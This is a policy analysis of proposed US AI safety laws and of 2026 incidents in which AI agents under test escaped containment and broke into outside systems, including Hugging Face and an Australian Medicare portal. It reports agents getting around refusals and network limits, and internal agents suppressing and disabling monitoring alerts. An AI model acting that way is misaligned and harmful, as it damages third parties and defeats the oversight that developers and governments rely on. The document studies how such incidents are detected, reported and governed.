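2. The secretary serves a provisional order on the developer, normally after giving it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the chance comes afterwards.
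3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the secretary has issued a final order with written reasons.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding from the facts at that time.

A company that ignored an order could pay up to $10 million a day. The licensed organisations would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Their warning would go straight to an official with the power to act on it, whereas AISI has no such route in Britain.

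The expiry dates put the burden on the government, since a restriction ends unless officials keep justifying it. A company would still have little protection in the first 45 days. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would hear the company's objections to the secretary's own order, and the courts could consider only constitutional claims until there was a final order.

This procedure would still be fairer than June's export-control freeze of Anthropic's models. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could try to get around that limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

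Other proposals are less developed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as part of a policy framework that Senator Mark Warner released in July. It would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software made to get around AI safety controls. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's framework would also rely on NIST, with standards that must change as risks do. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announces an outline by three House members from both parties.

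A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Development would therefore stay paused if the government failed to build capacity, whereas Winter and Bullock's approach would let companies continue in that case.

### A thirty-day clock and a slow agency

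Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would make testing before release compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The voluntary process that President Trump set up in June covers only the abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks.

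The NSA would have 30 days and could extend this once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

This last provision prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it would also weaken the law whenever the NSA had too few staff. Suppose a team needs 30 days to review a model, can handle one at a time, and receives a new one every 20 days. It would finish the first review 30 days after submission, the second after 40 because that model waits 10 days for its turn, and the next two after 50 and 60. The fifth would take 70 days, which is past the deadline even with the extension. From then on, the team could finish only two reviews for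 every three models it received, so a third of the models would reach the public without a complete review.

In the worked example from the first section, that would cut the detection rate from 80% to about 53% and raise the expected cost of waiting with capacity from 18 to 26. A second review team would solve the problem and be worth hiring at any cost below 8.

In practice submissions would be less regular. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models at almost the same time in September, and companies that learned when the NSA was busiest could submit their models then. Hurried reviewers might also send vague recommendations on the last day to meet the deadline. If Congress reversed the default, so that a model stayed off the market until its review was complete, slow reviews would delay companies' releases instead of letting unreviewed models reach the public. That would amount to a licence,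 and each new model would add ten days to a single team's queue.

One compromise would be to let the deadline expire for ordinary models but suspend it when reviewers have documented a specific danger. Congress could also require the NSA to report how many reviews it failed to finish. If the agency was overloaded, legislators would then find out before a dangerous model got through.

Gottheimer says private testers can't replace the NSA because they lack security clearances and enough staff. The NSA could soon be short of staff too, unless Congress gives it a budget along with the duty to test.

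### Who could pass these bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

A Senate majority normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and the president can veto what Congress passes. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and wants strict AI laws, thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, so at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House would have to join every Democrat. He thinks a more promising route is to attach popular measures to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the defence budget.

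Wiblin also argues that people should draft good laws now, because a frightening incident could suddenly make Congress willing to pass one. A careful draft would help, but it would prepare governments less well than a power already in law. Legislators would still need time to pass the draft, and in the angry mood Wiblin predicts, they might remove the time limits and hearings that make a power like FRONTIER's tolerable.

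### When federal law overrides the states

Congress can also forbid states to regulate AI, which is called preemption. Preemption has been the most disputed part of the federal proposals. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt in July 2025, and that an attempt through the defence bill also failed.

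There is a good case for one set of national rules. A developer trains a model once for the whole country and can't easily build a different one for California, so the strictest state tends to set the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also has classified information and foreign contacts that states lack. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make America fall behind China. So far, though, the main state safety laws are few and similar, and large developers can comply with them at modest cost.

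The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models for three years. States could still have enforced general laws and regulated models once they were in use, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that states have been a "backstop" while Congress stalled on technology. Three years is also a long time in this field. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can do kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time.

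The FRONTIER Act's override covers less but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Dropping the expiry date made the override close to permanent rather than a pause, because supporters of state laws would need a new act of Congress to undo it, with 60 votes in the Senate and probably the president's signature.

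A federal override of state laws would prevent states from acting if the federal agency proved too weak or too close to the industry. Congress would also lose the chance to compare different state rules, such as New York's and California's deadlines for incident reports. An early override could end Illinois's experiment with compulsory audits before anyone saw the results. FRONTIER would replace most of the state duties with federal ones, some of them stronger, so the public would not necessarily be less safe at first. But the public would depend on one regulator instead of several.

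The bill's timing makes that dependence riskier. The ban on state laws has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have a year to publish a safety framework under the federal rules and arrange an audit. Some protections in existing state laws could therefore lapse up to a year before the federal ones began, unless a court decided that those laws were not "new" duties.

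Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States would keep the power to go further, but companies would not get most of the uniformity they want. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

An if-then override might give both sides more of what they want. State laws on frontier models would stay in force until the federal agency had issued its rules, hired enough qualified people and completed its first round of audits. They would come back into force if the agency later missed its deadlines or lost most of its budget. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to lobby for a competent agency, and a future president could not close the agency without bringing back the state laws.

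## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of government readiness

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into computer systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them. Nobody had told the agents to attack those systems. The known damage is small, but a government that learned late of a minor break-in would probably have learned late of a serious one.

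In July OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the test began on 9 July and the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them in the test. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

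Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies in May, and calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's cases may have come earlier, since Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's misconfigured tests went back to April.

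In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. The agent then hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

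| Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems, from April (days unknown) | Apparently late July (day unknown) | European Commission, before 30 July (day unknown) | 30 July | EU demand for information, probably 29 August |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems, May (days unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | September (day unknown) | Unknown |
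| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | Australia, 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | Portal offline 15 September; parliamentary hearing 6 October |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, by 21 July; US government unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | EU demand for information, probably 29 August; California lawsuit 16 November |

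No government is known to have found any of these break-ins itself. In the worked example from the first section, the government that waits without preparing also has to rely on newspapers and company announcements. Some of the governments involved had prepared, but mostly by building laboratories to test models, and that testing does not reveal what a company's agents do during the company's own tests. AISI did catch an incident of this kind in July, but it involved AISI's own agents.

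### Medicare: 88 days from break-in to shutdown

The agent broke into the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The portal had refused its requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. The capacity to detect the break-in was missing for those 54 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's own email.

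OpenAI took another 29 days to send that email. It blamed the delay on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The email came 83 days after the break-in, or 84 counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

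The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

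The missing capacity here was a named recipient. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute had existed since early 2026 and was an obvious body to ask about a misbehaving agent. The agency's security chief still had not contacted it that afternoon, when someone from the minister's office asked whether he had.

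A better inbox would have helped less than these details suggest, because Services Australia was responsible for only about the last five of the 88 days that the portal stayed open after the break-in. A duty to report within 72 hours, like New York's, would have cut that time by 26 days, and perfect detection would have cut nearly all of it.

Australia could switch off its own portal, but it had no obvious way to order an American company to stop its tests. It also couldn't control when the news came out. On 18 September ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without the government's agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, two weeks after his government learned of it, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Repairs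 partly explain the government's delay, but an earlier warning could have helped other organisations with old data portals.

### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had ignored obvious signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

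Between 16 and 20 July, a named official to receive reports, with contacts at every frontier developer, could have shortened the search by asking each developer that same day to check its own agents. The American testing centre had agreements with five developers, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone there asked them to do this.

OpenAI stopped its agents without being ordered to. Had it refused to, the US government would have had to improvise, perhaps with an export-control order like the one it had used against Anthropic in June. The European Commission had no enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August.

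Even if the FRONTIER Act had been law, its emergency order might not have helped, because officials would have struggled to show that an attack on one company, Hugging Face, posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A lower threshold would have covered the attack, but it would also let officials stop a model over a fairly minor incident.

### Did anyone have to report?

California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and it seems not to have covered the Medicare breach either, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI may have sent the state a report anyway, but such reports are confidential and no public source says it did.

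A later discovery fits SB 53 better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This could count as reportable deception under the law, but OpenAI would have made that judgement itself, and the public does not know whether it filed a report.

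A duty to report serious incidents already applied in Europe. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). That means OpenAI informed them within about a day of linking its agents to the attack, well within the five days the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

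Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes the disclosure as a formal report that the Act may not have required.

The dispute is partly about when the Act starts to apply. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Diario TI reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The exemption applies more clearly to the prototype than to a commercial model.

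The Act is also unclear about how serious an incident must be before companies have to report it. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI had reported the earlier incident, and outsiders can't tell whether either decision followed the law.

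### Putting the Medicare breach through an escalation test

A clearer rule might resemble the flowchart proposed in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It uses eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates, and has three outcomes: "escalate" starts an international response, "alert" offers information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

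Suppose OpenAI had applied the flowchart to the Medicare breach on 12 August. A reasonable assessor might have answered like this:

| Criterion | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes, according to OpenAI's own records | Continue |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, because no field is excluded | Continue |
| 3. Did a model give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal dangerous weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Probably not, if the test had ended | Continue |
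| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Yes, with the Hugging Face attack | Assess the two together |
| 5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind? | No | Continue |
| 6. Do countries need to coordinate to contain its spread or warn others? | Debatable | Escalate if yes |
| 7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences in other countries? | Probably not | Continue |
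| 8. Does it reveal a danger that others may share? | Yes | Alert |

For the fourth criterion, the assessor looks for an earlier or later incident with the same root cause. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar use or setting, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins were 23 days apart, so they fall within all three limits. In both cases, an agent under test got around a barrier to find information.

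The sixth criterion is the hardest to assess. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents, so in hindsight the answer should probably have been yes. An assessor who knew only about the two break-ins might have answered no and ended at an alert. With either result, Australia should have received a warning in mid-August, about four weeks before the email.

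The flowchart would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because it starts only once somebody has detected an incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. Their fourth criterion also works best if one body can see incidents at every company. By 18 June, Google's and Anthropic's models had already entered other organisations' systems, but no government is known to have been aware.

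Gomez and colleagues also advise assessors to assume the worst plausible case when they don't yet know whether the harm is permanent. They base this advice on Arrow and Fisher's work on option value. An agency that downgrades an incident too early may lose the chance to respond. Services Australia rated the breach "low" on 15 September but was still checking its logs three days later. The low rating seems to have been right, but a higher provisional rating would have taken up a few hours of senior officials' time and might have brought in the AI Safety Institute sooner.

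The team has tested the proposed flowchart on only ten past incidents, which produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards, and acknowledges that other assessors might judge them differently. The flowchart could also generate many alerts. California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If every case led to a separate alert, officials might stop reading them carefully, which is a reason to group cases by cause.

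### What governments did next

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

The Commission didn't name the recipients of its August requests. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. It reportedly asked them about the same subjects as in the August requests, so these were probably the same letters. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. By mid-October,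 the Commission had not announced any breach of the law.

Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents and to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee that was already examining AI. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome compulsory reporting, which the government was considering. The government does not plan to introduce AI safety legislation until 2027.

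OpenAI changed its own practice sooner. Kwon said it now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, monitors models in real time during tests, and sounds an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company alerted the state within 48 hours, a large improvement on 83 days, but the new precautions had not prevented another break-in. OpenAI is also reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so it may find older cases.

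American officials mostly investigated under laws not written for AI. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

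A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI. Its account, in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the agents had escaped from an internal test. A law on product releases would therefore not have covered the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, claiming that the company had deceived the public about its safeguards and that its testing was a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an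 extensive and transparent effort, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order would matter much more than the fines he seeks, which are $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $200,000. But a lawsuit can take years. California took four months after OpenAI's disclosure to file one, and it still did not have a full list of the incidents.

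No legislature appears to have passed a law in response by early December, although OpenAI had asked California for a stronger one. The voluntary American testing framework was finished less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It is built around the release of new models, so it might not have covered a similar attack.

### Who decided to pause?

Meanwhile, the companies had slowed some of their own work. OpenAI said in an August update it had strengthened containment and slowed some training. Axios reported that the slowdown included a two-week pause in part of that training. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

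People who favour private governance can find considerable support in these incidents. The developers found most of the break-ins, told the victims and accepted real costs before any government ordered them to. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search for other incidents, which equals the American testing centre's annual budget every 20 days. No government could easily have done that search itself, because OpenAI owns the records and the computers.

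But private governance worked partly because one of the victims happened to be a capable technology company. OpenAI began this search only after the agents attacked Hugging Face, which, unlike Services Australia, had the skill to detect them. If the agents had attacked only organisations with weak defences, OpenAI might never have looked, and the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. In September, after OpenAI had resumed training, another agent got past network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI quickly stopped the run and announced a second, wider pause. Its judgement in August that the new safeguards were good enough seems to have been wrong, and no outside body had the authority to check it.

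In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws acknowledged that governments were too slow to keep up with AI developments. In a letter described in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they asked the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. They added that such a pact would not replace government action.

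Australia would not have learned about its portal from a pact alone. Governments learned of the incidents too late to choose how to respond during the summer. Australia could not warn its other agencies in August, and no public authority is known to have taken part in OpenAI's decision to restart. This did little harm because the incidents were mild. Legislators could require any developer that pauses work for safety reasons to tell a named agency why and, some days before resuming, to explain what has changed. This would not require a general power to halt development.
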